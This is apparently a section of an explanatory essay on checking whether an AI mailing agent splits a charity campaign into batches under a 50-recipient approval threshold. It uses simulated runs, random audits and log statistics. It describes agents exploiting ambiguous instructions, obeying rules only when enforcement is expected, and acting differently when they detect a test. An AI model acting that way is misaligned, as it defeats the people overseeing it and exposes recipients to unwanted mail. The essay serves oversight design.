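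Unlike a person, an agent can face the same decision many times. A reviewer can ask copies of it to invite 120 strangers in a simulated mail system, telling some that they need approval at 50 recipients, others at 80, and giving the rest no threshold. If batch sizes change with the stated threshold over many runs, the agent is planning around it. That can still respect the rule if, with a threshold of 50, the agent invites the 49 most suitable people and stops. If it later writes to the other 71 in further batches, it has divided the campaign.

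This evidence is about the agent and doesn't clear the owner. If the coordinator wrote "keep each batch under 50", the charity doesn't need a theory of machine intent.

### An agent that has the number

An agent may follow a rule only when it expects someone to enforce it, and send messages more freely otherwise. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, gave language models a goal that conflicted with a user's ambiguous instruction. Commercial models and the stronger open-source ones could identify the ambiguity and use it to pursue the goal they were given. The models that did so reasoned explicitly about the ambiguity and the conflict.

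Such reasoning could help a reviewer establish purpose, if the agent writes it down and the software saves it. The experiments used invented scenarios that didn't involve mass email, but an agent told to find as many supporters as possible while avoiding "mass messages" faces much the same conflict, and "mass messages" is very vague. The software should therefore contain the exact definition, even if the agent's instructions contain a simpler version.

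Keeping the threshold secret is unlikely to work for long, because the agent can infer it from which mailings the gate holds. Secrecy would also prevent an honest agent from asking for approval early. It is better to assume that the agent knows the threshold and to include some checks that don't depend on it.

The coordinator could, for example, review a random 5% of tasks below the threshold before they go out. The small-batch agent sends nine batches before the 30-day threshold applies, and the chance that at least one gets a random check is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. The agent can't lower this chance by making each batch smaller. With 1,170 tasks below 50 in a year, the coordinator would have about 59 more to check, which would take nearly five hours.

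Good behaviour in a simulation is weak evidence if the agent can tell it is in one. Chiappetta and Mahari raise a similar concern about systems that perform for an evaluation. The reviewer should therefore compare the simulated batches with those in the charity's real records.

### Signs of failure in the logs

In the charity's original record, tasks below 50 make up 5,600 of a total weighted count of 9,000, or 62%. If their share rises to 80% while the total stays about the same, the agents may be splitting the same work into smaller batches. More ordinary correspondence could also raise the share, but then the total would normally rise too.

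A single approval within seconds means little, because the coordinator may have read the draft earlier. If most approvals are that fast, the charity can queue a test mailing that contains an obvious mistake and can't be sent, then see whether the coordinator rejects it.

**Complaints from recipients.** Complaints are rare and come too late to stop the mailing, but they can reveal misses that no total would show. The owner should also look for them outside the agent's inbox. Willison reported that Rob Pike's complaint about the thank-you email he received led to discussions on Hacker News and a similar site, Lobsters. Any complaint about a mailing that the rule let through should become a new test case.

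**Totals bunched just below the threshold.** Suppose the charity carries out about 1,200 tasks in the year after it introduces the rule, as many as in the year before. The reviewer compares the number of tasks on either side of 50:

| Weighted count of the task | Year before the rule | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| 35 to 39 | 10 | 9 |
| 40 to 44 | 8 | 8 |
| 45 to 49 | 7 | 19 |
| 50 to 54 | 5 | 4 |
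| 55 to 59 | 4 | 3 |

The band just below the threshold grew from 7 tasks in the first year to 19 in the second, while the other bands hardly changed. If only chance were at work, each of those 26 tasks would be equally likely to fall in either year. The probability of 19 or more falling in the second year would then be about 1.4%, the same as getting at least 19 heads in 26 coin tosses. Something has probably changed, but the calculation doesn't show what.

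American tax investigators often acted on such a pattern before asking for an explanation. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) examined 235 warrant applications and similar documents, and 89% of them listed cash transactions between $9,000 and $10,000. In 252 of 278 cases, the money came from a legal source. Investigators held 210 of 229 interviews only after seizing the money. In 54 of the interviews, the owners gave reasonable explanations, such as an insurance policy that restricted larger amounts, but TIGTA could confirm that anyone had considered the explanation in only 11 of these.

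In 141 interviews, the owners knew about the reporting requirement and admitted to staying below $10,000 on purpose. The pattern was a fairly good sign that people were avoiding the threshold, but weak evidence of another crime. American regulators now say that transactions near the threshold don't by themselves require a report of suspicious activity. The charity should likewise respond to bunching by asking questions before it restricts anyone.

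The reviewer therefore opens the 19 tasks. In twelve of them, the agent messaged exactly 48 people. A local college had booked the charity's hall, which has 48 seats, for twelve repair courses, and the agent sent directions to every participant. The participants had dealt only with the college, so each counts as a stranger. The dates match the hall's calendar, no two courses share participants, and the hall had 48 seats long before the charity chose a threshold of 50.

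Without the courses, seven tasks remain in the band, the same number as the year before. Avoidance would probably also have reduced the number of tasks just above the threshold, but that number has barely changed. The reviewer would have had more reason to worry if the twelve tasks had ranged from 45 to 49 people, used the same text and together covered one long list of names.
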